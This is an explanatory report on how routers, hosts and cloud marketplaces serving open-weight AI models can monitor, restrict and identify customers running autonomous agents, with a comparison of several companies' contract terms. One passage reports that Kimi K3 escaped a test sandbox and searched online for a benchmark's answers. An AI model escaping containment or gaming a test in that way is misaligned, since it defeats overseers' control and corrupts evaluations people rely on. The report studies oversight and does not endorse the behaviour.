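# Companies that host open-weight AI models: how far they can oversee autonomous use

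## Who runs an open-weight model when a customer calls it over the internet

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and alter it, but the largest models need hardware that many customers don't have. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, and a model of that size needs a rack of specialized processors. Many customers therefore pay another company to run the model and send their requests to that company over the internet. A host is a company, such as Together AI or Fireworks, that sells this service for a model it did not develop.

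Requests to a model can come from a program as well as a person. An agent framework is a program that calls a model, reads the reply, carries out any action specified in it, and calls the model again with the result. The customer's use of the model is autonomous when the framework repeats this cycle without a person approving each step. Hosts and their partners seek this business. For example, Hugging Face, best known for storing published models, begins its guide to hosted models with setup instructions for coding agents.

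A developer that keeps a model's weights private, as Anthropic does with its Claude models, can monitor what agents do with the model because every request passes through systems that the developer or its cloud partners run. The developer of an open-weight model may not handle the request. Whether anyone else is monitoring it depends first on which companies do, and there can be several.

### The companies between the developer and the customer

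The developer trains the model and decides to publish it. A weights repository then stores the files for others to download. The main one is the Hugging Face Hub. Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), writing for the company in *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, say that every major open-weight release now appears there. A repository's operator can take a model down but cannot see what people do with the copies they already have.

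A specialist host loads the weights onto processors it owns or rents and sells the model's replies, usually by the token (a word or a fragment of one). The host chooses which models to offer. Featherless, for example, offers more than 6,700 open-weight models and automatically adds any model with at least 100 downloads. As described, this rule doesn't require anyone to examine a model before it is added.

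A router gives a customer one account and passes each request to one of many hosts. The largest router is OpenRouter. When it announced in August 2026 that it was joining the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) said it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day across open and closed models.

A cloud marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock, is a catalog of models that a large cloud company offers its existing customers. The cloud company runs the model, and the customer pays for it on the same bill as storage and servers. A router can also send requests to a marketplace. OpenRouter's front page uses one of Anthropic's Claude models as an example, and requests for that model can go to Google, Anthropic or Amazon Bedrock.

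Finally, some companies only rent out processors, and the customer installs the weights and runs the model. This is known as self-hosting. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that companies supplying computing power for AI have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. That is probably enough to tell a large training run from other work, but finer details, such as what data a customer trains on, require direct access to the customer's code and data. A company that hosts the model, by contrast, has to process the customer's text to answer it.

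One company can fill several of these roles. Together AI sells hosted models and also rents out clusters of processors, so it may handle every prompt from one customer and know almost nothing about what another is running. Hugging Face operates the repository and is also on its own list of hosts, as is the Chinese model developer Z.ai.

### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a website keeps failing its tests. The agent framework, which runs on the programmer's laptop, sends a request to a router. The request contains the instruction, a description of the tools the model may use (such as reading a file or running a command), and a secret key that identifies an account.

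The router checks the key, charges the account and picks a host. Hugging Face's *Inference Providers*, the documentation for its own routing service, describes a proxy between the application and the hosts. As that documentation stood before November 2026, a single Hugging Face token covered identification and billing at all the hosts. The proxy chose the fastest host by default, but a customer could ask for the cheapest or name a particular one. If a host was unavailable, the proxy sent requests to another.

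The host feeds the text to the model and computes a reply. For an agent, the reply is often a tool call, a short piece of structured text that specifies a tool and how to use it. The command runs only after the reply goes back through the router to the laptop, where the framework reads the tool call and carries it out. The framework then adds the command's output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation as the next request. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call, or when the framework or the programmer stops it.

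| Party | Account | Text | Weights | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, on the customer's machine | Holds the customer's key | Has all of it, including the result of every action | Does not run them | Carries them out |
| Router | Holds the customer's account | Handles every request and reply that it passes on | Does not run them | Takes no part |
| Host | Deals with the router, or with the customer if there is no router | Handles the requests that reach it | Runs them | Usually takes no part |
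| Company renting processors to the host | Has the host as its customer | Has no need to read it | Supplies the hardware | Takes no part |

Because the framework resends the conversation at each step, a single late request can contain the history of the whole run, including the output of earlier commands. But the host sees only what the framework puts into the request. It cannot tell whether a command ran or what else the program did in the meantime. If the request comes through a router, the host may not know who the customer is either. The host doesn't usually run the agent's commands, but Together AI also offers sandboxes, which are computing environments for AI development, and a customer who runs the commands in one moves those actions onto Together AI's machines.

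Companies in this market present the separation as an advantage. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* divides the business into model, inference (running the model), gateways and routers, harness (the agent framework) and tools. It recommends keeping each layer independent so that a customer can swap in a new model in minutes. This independence also makes oversight harder, because the company that could recognize a customer, the company that could read the text and the program that acts may be connected only by the messages they pass.

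A single call to an open-weight model can involve three companies. On November 16, 2026, Hugging Face replaced its own router with OpenRouter's, which sends language-model requests to more than 80 hosts, as Hanouti and colleagues explain. Customers keep their Hugging Face token and need not change their code. A Japanese news item, らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026), reproduces more of the announcement, including how OpenRouter picks a host for each call. It chooses on live price, speed and reliability, and tries another host if the first one fails. OpenRouter measured 46% fewer capacity errors with the new routing. Customers can still name a host or exclude some.

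When a programmer uses a Hugging Face account, OpenRouter may now direct the requests to a host such as Together AI, which may itself be renting the processors. The announced criteria for choosing the host do not include how closely it supervises its customers. Because the host is chosen separately for each call, one agent's run can be split among several hosts, each handling only some of the steps. The router is then the only outside company sure to have handled every request.

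Even the router may not know every company that handles a request. In its November 22 notice *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three hosts after outside researchers found evidence that some were not following their data policies. It was also checking network paths to see whether hosts might be forwarding requests to third parties. If a host resold another company's service without saying so, that other company could also read the text and could in principle intervene, without the customer or the router knowing.

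### Safeguards that travel with the weights and safeguards that stay behind

Models can have two kinds of safeguard, and only the first comes with the weights when another company downloads them. A model-level safeguard is a restraint trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. A service-level safeguard is a measure that the company running the model takes, such as filtering requests, monitoring accounts or suspending customers.

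Moonshot provided a good example of the first kind in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot then compared two versions on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. Every host that serves the released weights therefore serves the version that is less capable at hacking, even if the host has not considered cybersecurity.

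The cuts had a modest effect, however. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the same tasks, so training had raised the score by about 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by fewer than ten. Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so a customer who wanted the missing skill could find it in another model.

Model-level safeguards also last only as long as nobody retrains the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern AI while it is running, concludes that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) removes the restraints inside a model, while controls on the platform outside it can persist. Leaving material out of the training data is probably harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. To undo a refusal, someone only has to train the model to comply, whereas teaching it a skill it never learned requires supplying the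 missing material. Moonshot's figures do not show how much harder this is, because they compare two versions that Moonshot trained itself, neither of which an outsider had retrained.

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models are a useful reference for service-level safeguards. Its *Usage Policy* describes a Safeguards Team that detects and monitors violations. If the company suspects one, it may warn the customer or slow, limit, suspend or end the customer's access. The policy sets out these powers but doesn't show how often Anthropic uses them. Anthropic's products also have real-time safeguards, and the policy has separate guidelines for agentic use. The version in force took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and it covers both direct customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

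A host that downloads an open-weight model gets the results of the developer's training, but no monitoring team and no history of which accounts have caused trouble. If it wants either, it has to build or buy it.

Developers of open-weight models also sell access to them, however, so not every customer of a host is choosing it over Anthropic's service. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its apps and its own paid interface on the day it announced the model, with the weights to follow by November 4. For a customer who wants that model, the alternative to a host is Moonshot, and a host could be stricter or more lenient than Moonshot. Whether a host provides less oversight than the developer's own service therefore depends on the developer.

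### Hosts as control points

A control point is a party whose position lets it see, refuse or stop a use of AI. Hosts have drawn attention as possible control points because the developer, the more obvious one, loses that position when it publishes a model's weights. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can change the model or withdraw it for everyone, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Forkast points out that others can copy Kimi K3's weights and run them on machines with no network connection, out of reach of any central monitoring.

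Tests of what these models can do on their own have made the question of who runs them more pressing. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that government testers gave Kimi K3 a multi-step simulated attack on a company's network, ending in data theft, and that it reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the testers regarded as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026, had reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. The testers judged that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it a way into the network. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and it warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by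 a wide margin*.

Malicious customers are one concern, but an agent can also do something its user never asked for. Constantin notes that in August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox and looked online for a benchmark's answers. Checking the user's intentions would not have helped there.

The case for relying on hosts is that a large model has to run somewhere, and hosts control the machines it runs on. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) observe in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that large language models reach users mostly through cloud services, where the provider's catalog, billing and rate limits shape what people can build. But they study llama.cpp, free software that runs models on a user's own computer, outside any host's control. It can fit a model with seven billion parameters into an ordinary computer's memory by storing each weight in as few as four bits. Ansari also reviews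 work by other researchers who argue that capable open-weight models make control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete, and that restricting access to such models may only displace the risk. The strength of these objections depends on how much use passes through hosts and how easily a customer refused by one host can go elsewhere.

The most common framework for such intermediaries comes from Heim and colleagues, who gave companies that supply computing power four roles: securer, record-keeper, verifier and enforcer. They compare these companies with airlines, which the law requires to keep passenger records, check identities and in some cases deny boarding. Their paper is mainly about the training and large-scale deployment of the most advanced models. It expressly excludes services that offer ready-made models, as hosts do, though they add in a footnote that the four roles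 "could still help" if governments wanted to regulate those services. Ansari argues that the idea carries over to running models, but that nobody has worked out how to put it into practice. Hosts receive a large number of small requests, many of them written by programs, whereas a company renting out a training cluster has a few large customers with long jobs.

As a securer, a supplier of computing power protects AI models and customers' data from theft and attack. A company that hosts open-weight models has little reason to guard weights that anyone can download, but it still has to protect customers' prompts, their account keys and any private versions of a model that customers have trained.

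A record-keeper holds information that lets investigators trace a use of AI to a real person or company after something has gone wrong. Heim and colleagues mean fairly general records, such as how much computing power a customer used. A host could record the account, time and model for each request, and also keep the text. But if a request comes through a router, the account in the host's records may be the router's, and an investigator would then need the router's records too.

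A verifier checks who customers are and what they are doing. A host has its clearest advantage over a company that only rents out processors in this role, because the evidence passes through the host's systems. The role also intrudes most on privacy, because the evidence consists of what customers write. Ansari adds that the company running the model may itself be dishonest, for example about which model it is serving. Ansari judges that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement already have a commercial technical basis, but only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not highly capable. The ratings also rest on evidence from four vendors and focus on major commercial providers, so they do not show that a small specialist host has any of these mechanisms in place.

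An enforcer restricts or cuts off access. Heim and colleagues give the example of disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. A host can refuse a request, slow an account down or close it, which cuts off the replies that tell an agent's framework what to do next. This does not undo commands the framework has already run. The framework can also continue with another host, because the conversation is still on the customer's machine and can be sent there.

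## What the hosts' contracts forbid, permit and leave to the customer

A host's power to refuse a request or close an account comes from the contract its customer accepted. Hosts publish their standard terms, but large customers may negotiate different ones. Together AI, for example, lets customers add an order form or an addendum to its standard agreement.

Five questions help in judging how much oversight the terms provide for:

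- What does the host forbid? A specific ban, such as one on breaking into other people's computers, is easier to apply than a general ban on illegal use.
- Do the terms mention agents that run unattended? Rules for a person typing into a chat window may not suit a program that sends thousands of requests overnight.
- Does the host promise to monitor use, or only reserve the right to? A host that "may monitor" keeps its word even if it never looks.
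- What can the host do after a breach?
- Who answers for harm to other people?

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes requests to so many hosts that its terms cover an unusually large part of this market. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on August 31, restrict harmful use mainly by banning illegal purposes and breaches of "Model Terms", the terms that apply to each model. Most of the other bans protect OpenRouter's business, such as those on reselling access or opening several accounts to get around usage limits. A customer whose agent broke into a stranger's network would violate the ban on illegal use, and probably another on violating third parties' rights, but no clause deals specifically with hacking outside OpenRouter's own systems.

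The clauses on use and conduct don't mention AI agents either. The closest they come is a ban on scripts and robots that copy information from OpenRouter's site and services. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their account keys, "whether or not authorized by you", unless OpenRouter caused it by breaking the contract. That includes anything an agent does that its user never asked for. OpenRouter also treats the use of outside tools that connect to an account, which probably include agent frameworks, as a matter between the customer and the tool's maker.

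OpenRouter's terms state that it is "under no obligation to edit or control Inputs", but it may screen, edit or block any input that it judges to be illegal, objectionable or in breach of the terms. It names two things it screens for with automated tools, known child sexual abuse material and malware. Such tools often work by matching files against ones already identified, a method that would not catch an agent planning a new attack in ordinary English. The clause covers inputs but not the model's replies. This matters less for agents, because the agent framework sends earlier replies back to the model as part of the next input.

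OpenRouter requires customers to get written approval before red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. It often grants or denies requests within five business days, and it warns that its own "monitoring systems" and those of the model providers will flag anyone who goes ahead without approval. This is more definite than "may screen", but it concerns attacks on models, not attacks that customers carry out with them. OpenRouter also runs a model that sorts inputs into categories, which could in principle help with oversight, but the clause on it covers only anonymized usage statistics, such as the rankings on OpenRouter's site.

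OpenRouter's terms let it close an account at any time "for any reason or no reason", with or without notice. It can also cut off access to a single model if it reasonably believes that a customer has violated or may violate that model's terms, or if the model's provider asks it to. Customers who break the terms lose any unused credit, but OpenRouter refunds those it drops for other reasons within 30 days.

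OpenRouter's terms place most of the responsibility for harm on customers. Customers alone must evaluate the model's outputs and arrange "appropriate" human review and safeguards. The terms don't define "appropriate", so for an agent it could mean approving every command or reading a log the next morning. If someone makes a claim against OpenRouter over a customer's use, the customer has to cover the cost. OpenRouter also limits its liability to a customer to the past year's payments or $100, whichever is greater. These clauses only divide costs between OpenRouter and its customer, and the law determines what a court might order OpenRouter to pay an injured outsider.

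OpenRouter may have stricter rules outside its terms of service. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a separate acceptable use policy for OpenRouter, last captured on September 4, 2026. Its summary mentions bans on child sexual abuse material, weapons of mass destruction, unlawful surveillance and systematic deception, but no rule on agents. This is weak evidence, because ConductAtlas says in its entry on the weapons ban that it did not have the policy's exact wording. The clauses on prohibited conduct and termination in OpenRouter's terms of service do not mention such a policy.

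### Together AI, Fireworks and Amazon Bedrock

Together AI's terms, dated May 19, 2026, contain a short list of forbidden uses. Customers may not communicate material that is libelous, obscene, harmful to minors or unlawful, or that encourages conduct that could be a crime. They also may not probe the service's security without authorization, send malware through it, or use it for competitive benchmarking. As with OpenRouter, an attack on someone else's computers falls under the general bans on unlawful use, and no clause mentions agents.

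Together AI "may monitor" customers' use to check that they are complying, but other clauses narrow what it can look at. Customers can turn on zero data retention, after which the company keeps their prompts and outputs only as long as it needs to process each request. It may use technical records such as system logs to watch for abuse, but these records exclude the customer's content, and the company promises not to use them in a way that identifies the customer. Staff probably could not trace abuse to an account from those records without breaking that promise. A filter that examined requests as they arrived would probably be compatible with both commitments.

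Together AI has narrower grounds than OpenRouter for suspending a customer, but they are better suited to oversight. It may suspend one if it determines that the customer has broken the agreement, if the law requires it, or if it sees "a credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or anyone else. It could therefore stop an agent that was attacking an outsider before working out which rule the customer had broken. The outsider could not demand this under the agreement, which expressly gives third parties no rights. Customers are responsible for their inputs and outputs, but the standard terms do not require them to cover Together AI's costs if someone makes a claim against it.

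Fireworks leaves itself more discretion over what counts as misuse. As of spring 2026, it banned illegal or deceptive use, use that promotes hatred or violence, and anything that may be "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)" to itself or anyone else, according to ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*. The last category could cover an agent that had gone out of control, although the clause doesn't mention agents. ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service* reports that Fireworks may suspend or close an account with or without cause, and that a business customer is responsible for everything its employees and contractors do on the platform. But under Fireworks AI's *Zero data retention*, the company does not store prompts or replies for open models unless the customer agrees. To use its discretion, it would have to notice a problem while handling the request, infer one from metadata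 such as token counts, or receive a complaint.

On Amazon Bedrock, the contract depends on who sells the model. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Alibaba's Qwen models as sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), under the licenses Alibaba published with them. Anthropic sells its own models on Bedrock, and customers who use them accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. Two Bedrock customers running the same agent framework can therefore be subject to very different rules. Different agreements may also apply in AWS's separate catalog, Bedrock Marketplace, even to models that appear in both places.

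According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company "may use automated abuse detection mechanisms" to find breaches of its own terms or those of the model providers. AWS makes customers responsible for what they and their users put into the service and generate with it. For certain models, AWS stores inputs and outputs to detect abuse.

The table compares these terms with Anthropic's.

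| Company | Forbidden uses | Rules on agents | Monitoring | Response to a breach | Responsibility for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Illegal use, breaches of model terms, red teaming without approval | None in the clauses on use and conduct | May screen inputs, but has no duty to control them | May close an account for any reason | Customer, who also covers claims against OpenRouter |
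| Together AI | Unlawful, libelous or obscene material; encouraging crime | None | May monitor use | May suspend for a breach, a credible risk of harm or a legal requirement | Customer answers for inputs and outputs |
| Fireworks AI | Illegal, deceptive or violent use; anything it considers harmful or objectionable | None in the clause on prohibited uses | Does not store prompts to open models by default | May close an account with or without cause | Business customer answers for staff and contractors |
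| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | Breaches of AWS's or the model provider's terms | Anthropic's rules apply to Anthropic's models | May use automated detection; stores text for certain models | Anthropic may suspend use of its own models | Customer answers for inputs and outputs |
| Anthropic | A long list, including unauthorized hacking and weapons development | Specific examples, and human control of high-risk physical actions | States that it monitors | May warn, slow, limit, suspend or end access | Customer covers claims over inputs and policy breaches |

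### Rules written for agents

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of what customers may not use an agent to do. They may not have it install backdoors without authorization, run commands to gain higher privileges on a system, use stored credentials to change another person's account, manage multiple accounts to evade detection, or spam emergency services.

According to its *Usage Policy Update*, Anthropic published this guidance with a new section on cyberattacks, after reporting in March 2025 on malicious uses of Claude. A company that monitors its customers can revise its rules when it finds a new kind of misuse, but a host that stores no prompts would depend more on other people's reports to learn of new misuse.

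Anthropic does not forbid unattended agents and requires close human supervision only for certain high-risk uses. Under the current policy, a qualified person must review recommendations in areas such as law and medicine before anyone relies on them. If a customer uses an Anthropic model for high-risk control of physical equipment, a qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and limits on speed, force and the like must not depend on the model's output.

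A coding agent working overnight on its owner's systems would not normally need any of this. The commercial terms for Anthropic's models on Bedrock, which AWS reproduces, leave it to customers to decide where human review is appropriate, much as OpenRouter does.

Some developers have restricted unattended use more directly. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, found that AI21 Labs barred customers from automatically posting generated content where more than 100 people might see it. Four other developers banned automated posting. A host could write a similar rule for agents, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent spends money or changes a system its user doesn't own. The host would struggle to enforce the rule because a request usually contains no reliable evidence of whether a person approved the previous step.

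### How a model's license reaches the host's customers

A developer that publishes a model's weights can set conditions on their use in a license, and hosts pass these conditions on in their own contracts. OpenRouter requires customers to follow the model's terms and to make their own users do the same. Together AI makes customers responsible for complying with the model's terms, which override Together AI's own terms if the two conflict.

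Together AI also links to several licenses at the end of its agreement. In October 2026 it added one for Meta's Muse-Spark-Open model, according to ConductAtlas' *Together AI Terms of Service*, but the agreement is still dated May. Comparing saved copies is therefore a more reliable way to check a host's terms for changes than looking at the date at the top.

Customers may find it hard to know which terms apply. OpenRouter expects them to review the terms for each model before using it, but warns that its own list may contain incorrect or missing terms. Providers can change their terms, and a customer who keeps using the model accepts the new version. With automatic routing, one agent's run may pass through several hosts with different rules, and no one is likely to read each host's terms before the run reaches it.

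Many open-weight models come with no use restrictions for hosts to pass on to customers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% used permissive open-source licenses, mostly Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). The proportions may differ for hosted use, because the most-downloaded models aren't necessarily the ones that hosts' customers use most.

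Permissive licenses let people use, change and redistribute a model for almost any purpose. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for a developer's separate use policy, because the license grants broad, unconditional rights and already lists all the conditions for redistribution. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' documentation nor their licenses mention it.

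A host can set its own rules for a model with a permissive license, because the license governs the weights and the host's contract governs the service. The host's rules are then often the only contractual limit on what the customer does, and the customer can escape them by downloading the weights.

Even where a license restricts use, the developer may have trouble enforcing it. These licenses depend on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. A host is in a stronger position because it can make customers accept its terms when they open an account.

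Some licenses put conditions on the host as well. Under Meta's policy for Llama 2, which Klyman quotes, a licensee agrees not to "use, or allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes. Read literally, this makes a host answerable to Meta for what its customers do. Meta's Llama licenses also require the licensee to cover claims against Meta that arise from the licensee's use or distribution of the model. Alibaba's license for an older model, Qwen-VL, restricted firms with more than 100 million users, but that limit doesn't affect how closely a host supervises its customers.

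Such conditions may not change a host's behavior much. Klyman cites a legal argument that, under a similar family of licenses, companies that take the license have no duty to enforce its restrictions on anyone further down the chain, and that the developer cannot sue those parties either. The Llama 2 wording comes closest to an oversight duty, but it does not require a host to check what its customers are doing.

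### What earlier research found about enforcement

Klyman went line by line through the policies of 30 developers, as they stood in April 2024, and recorded which of 127 distinct restrictions each contained. Anthropic's policy had 69 and Together's had seven. Together counted as a developer because it had released its own model.

All 30 policies banned illegal content. Klyman points out that such catch-all bans cover many harms that a policy doesn't name, so a policy with a short list of specific bans isn't necessarily weak. Twenty-one policies explicitly prohibited content harmful to children, but only seven explicitly prohibited content related to weapons.

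*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) reports that all ten leading developers Stanford researchers examined in 2023 published their permitted and prohibited uses. But only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

Disclosure had improved somewhat by 2024. Klyman reports that of 14 developers in a later set of transparency reports, ten gave some general details about enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave reasons. The two groups of developers differed, so some of the improvement may reflect which companies took part. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

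A company that hosts models from several developers may also have to deal with several different policies. Klyman compared pairs of policies across the 127 restrictions and found that Anthropic's matched those of the other developers on AWS less than 60% of the time. To enforce them all, AWS would need different filters and procedures for different models. It could instead apply the strictest rule to every model, but that would block uses that some developers allow. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built tools to enforce developers' policies. That finding is more than two years old, but the terms that OpenRouter and Together AI use in 2026 still make the customer responsible for complying with each model's conditions.

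### Two readings of a broad termination clause

A clause that lets a host close an account for any reason could help it stop a harmful agent, because the host's evidence is usually incomplete. The host may see a few steps that look like an attack but be unable to tell whether the customer owns the target system. If the contract required proof of a breach, the agent might finish before the host could establish one. OpenRouter and Fireworks can act on suspicion. OpenRouter also disclaims liability for suspending or closing an account, which reduces its legal risk when it acts without being sure.

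A host could also use the same clause for reasons unrelated to safety, such as dropping a customer who costs too much or attracts bad publicity. ConductAtlas has found this type of provision at 267 of the companies it tracks, which also include Mailchimp, TikTok and Tinder, so its presence in a host's contract may reflect standard legal drafting. Klyman argues that use policies let companies shift responsibility to users, and that some companies may publish them mainly for public relations, since a policy costs nothing if nobody enforces it.

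Wide discretion can also harm legitimate users. Klyman notes that companies may ban researchers who test models for weaknesses, and that rules against drug-related content can obstruct groups that try to make drug use less dangerous. If OpenRouter cuts off a customer's account by mistake, the customer may get no explanation and is unlikely to recover more than unused credit.

A host can use a termination clause to stop a dangerous agent even if its lawyers wrote the clause only to protect the company. But the host must first notice the agent and be willing to lose a paying customer, and the clause requires neither. Together AI's clause mentions harm to third parties, which is better evidence of a safety purpose than OpenRouter's "any reason or no reason", but Together AI may still choose not to use it. A contract would provide more assurance if it committed the host to specific steps, such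 as screening for cyberattacks or answering abuse reports within a set time. AWS comes closest among these hosts by committing to store inputs and outputs for abuse detection, but only for certain models.

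## How hosts establish who their customers are

Closing an account stops a customer only if the host can recognize the same person opening another. By accepting OpenRouter's terms, every new customer declares that OpenRouter has never suspended or removed them, but someone willing to attack a stranger's network will probably lie about this. A ban works better when it is tied to something that takes time or money to replace, such as a bank card or a passport.

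A host that knows who its customer is can also contact them when an agent does something its user never asked for, and can give investigators a name after an attack. But a person with a clean record can pass every check and then misuse the service.

### What hosts ask for at sign-up

Under its terms, OpenRouter requires very little information from customers. They must be at least 18 and may have to give an email address or other contact information. They then buy credits through the payment companies Stripe or Coinbase, in purchases of $5 to $25,000, a limit that doesn't cap their total spending. Those who pay through Coinbase use cryptocurrency and promise that the money doesn't come from crime. OpenRouter can also demand information to confirm that a customer is following a model's terms, but it doesn't commit to checking anyone's identity.

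According to Together AI's billing documentation, a new customer must buy at least $15 of credits before creating an account key, and free credits don't count. The company's *What are Credit Packs?* adds that the card must be "directly tied to a bank account", which rules out prepaid and virtual cards. Customers can also pay from a US bank account after entering their full name and authorizing the link through their bank. Each transfer is limited to $50,000, or $100,000 for customers with a Scale or Enterprise contract, and every account must keep a valid card on file. These rules probably exist to prevent failed payments, but Together AI also benefits indirectly from the identity checks that banks must carry out on their account holders.

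New Fireworks customers can spend $1 of credit before adding a payment method, according to Fireworks' *What happens when I finish my $1 credit?* Unless Fireworks has some other way to spot repeat sign-ups, a banned customer could return with a new email address and get another $1.

Higher limits at Fireworks depend on payment. According to its *Account quotas* in June 2026, Fireworks allowed 10 requests a minute without a payment method or credits, and up to 6,000 with both. Customers with a valid payment method and billing profile could spend up to $50 a month, and those who had spent or added $5,000 could spend up to $50,000. Fireworks later applied these spending caps only to older accounts that pay after use, and let prepaid customers set their own. Customers could not raise their limits by proving who they were under either version.

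Both hosts' largest customers deal with sales staff. Fireworks asked customers who wanted unlimited spending to contact it, and Together AI's *Build Tiers and rate limits* (2025) directed those who outgrew its top standard tier to its sales team. A salesperson would normally learn the company's name and who signs on its behalf, but neither host describes an identity check at this stage.

AWS asks for more information than the specialist hosts do. Customers provide an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number, to which AWS sends a code. AWS calls this phone check identity verification, although the code proves only that the customer controls the number. Personal and business accounts have the same features, so a company gains nothing by choosing a business account.

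AWS verifies customers' identity where the law requires it. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, rules from the national cybersecurity agency require it to collect and validate customers' identity information before giving them access. The customer's name must exactly match the name on an official document, such as a certificate of incorporation for a business. AWS could presumably extend this process to other countries, at some cost.

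Developers don't necessarily check every customer of their own services either. Anthropic requires its commercial customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and how they use the service, and AWS includes the same clause in its terms for Anthropic's models on Bedrock. Ansari reports that Anthropic's privacy policy covers identity documents and biometric data, which the company collects only in certain circumstances.

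### What each item reveals

| Item | What it reveals | Who usually holds it | How a banned customer could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | A way to reach the customer, and sometimes an employer | The company where the customer signed up | Open a free mailbox |
| Bank card | A person or company that a bank has identified | The payment processor and the bank | Use another card |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Past payments, but no name by itself | The payment processor | Create another wallet |
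| Phone number | A subscriber, where phone companies register them | The company where the customer signed up, and the phone company | Buy another number |
| Company registration | A legal name, and often the directors | A public registry, and any host that asks for it | Register another company |
| Network address | An approximate location and an internet provider | The company that receives the request directly | Connect through another network |

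One company may not hold all of this information. According to its privacy policy, Together AI may collect data including customers' network addresses, email addresses and details about their organization. But an outside processor takes the card details, and Together AI keeps only confirmation of the payment. Together AI would need the processor's help to find out whether a new customer is using a banned customer's card.

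A network address can also mislead a host about where a user is. If an agent runs on a rented server, the address points to the server's location, which may be far from the user. If the request comes through a router, the host sees the router's address. OpenRouter tries to tell model providers which country each request came from, but warns that this information isn't always accurate.

### How resale hides the customer

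Suppose a small company sells a coding agent and buys access to models from OpenRouter, which sends the requests to a host. The host's customer is OpenRouter, whose customer is the small company. Only the small company has dealt with the person running the agent, and it may know only an email address. If the host recognizes an attack, it can refuse the request, but closing OpenRouter's account could cut off everyone who reaches the host through OpenRouter. OpenRouter can close the small company's account, but that would cut off all the agent's other users.

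The contracts pass responsibility down this chain but don't oblige companies to report information to those above them. The OpenRouter clauses that make customers responsible for their own users don't require anyone to identify those users.

A ban on resale only partly solves the problem. Together AI's standard terms forbid customers to resell its services or offer them "on a standalone basis", so a router would presumably need a separate agreement, which could include its own identification rules. But the ban appears to allow applications that use a model as one component. Similarly, OpenAI's business customers may not resell or lease access to their accounts on its own service, but they may build applications for others and are responsible for what those users do.

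A verified account can be used by people the host hasn't verified. The Indian cloud company E2E Networks checks the identity of the person who signs up, and that check covers everyone they invite, according to its *Complete customer validation (KYC)*. Someone who steals an account key also appears to the host as the verified customer.

### Egan and Heim's proposal for large training jobs

The most detailed plan for identifying customers in this industry concerns model training. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that supply computing power to identify their largest AI customers. The proposal is based on the "know your customer" rules for banks.

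The supplier would add up the computation each customer had used, which it can work out from the processor hours it bills. It would watch for customers approaching a threshold, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of it. Before crossing the threshold, a customer would have to provide proof of incorporation and the names of its directors. It would also have to give the names, home addresses and government identification numbers of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least a quarter of it.

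The supplier would check these details against official registries, ask what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would report high-risk customers to the government and cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

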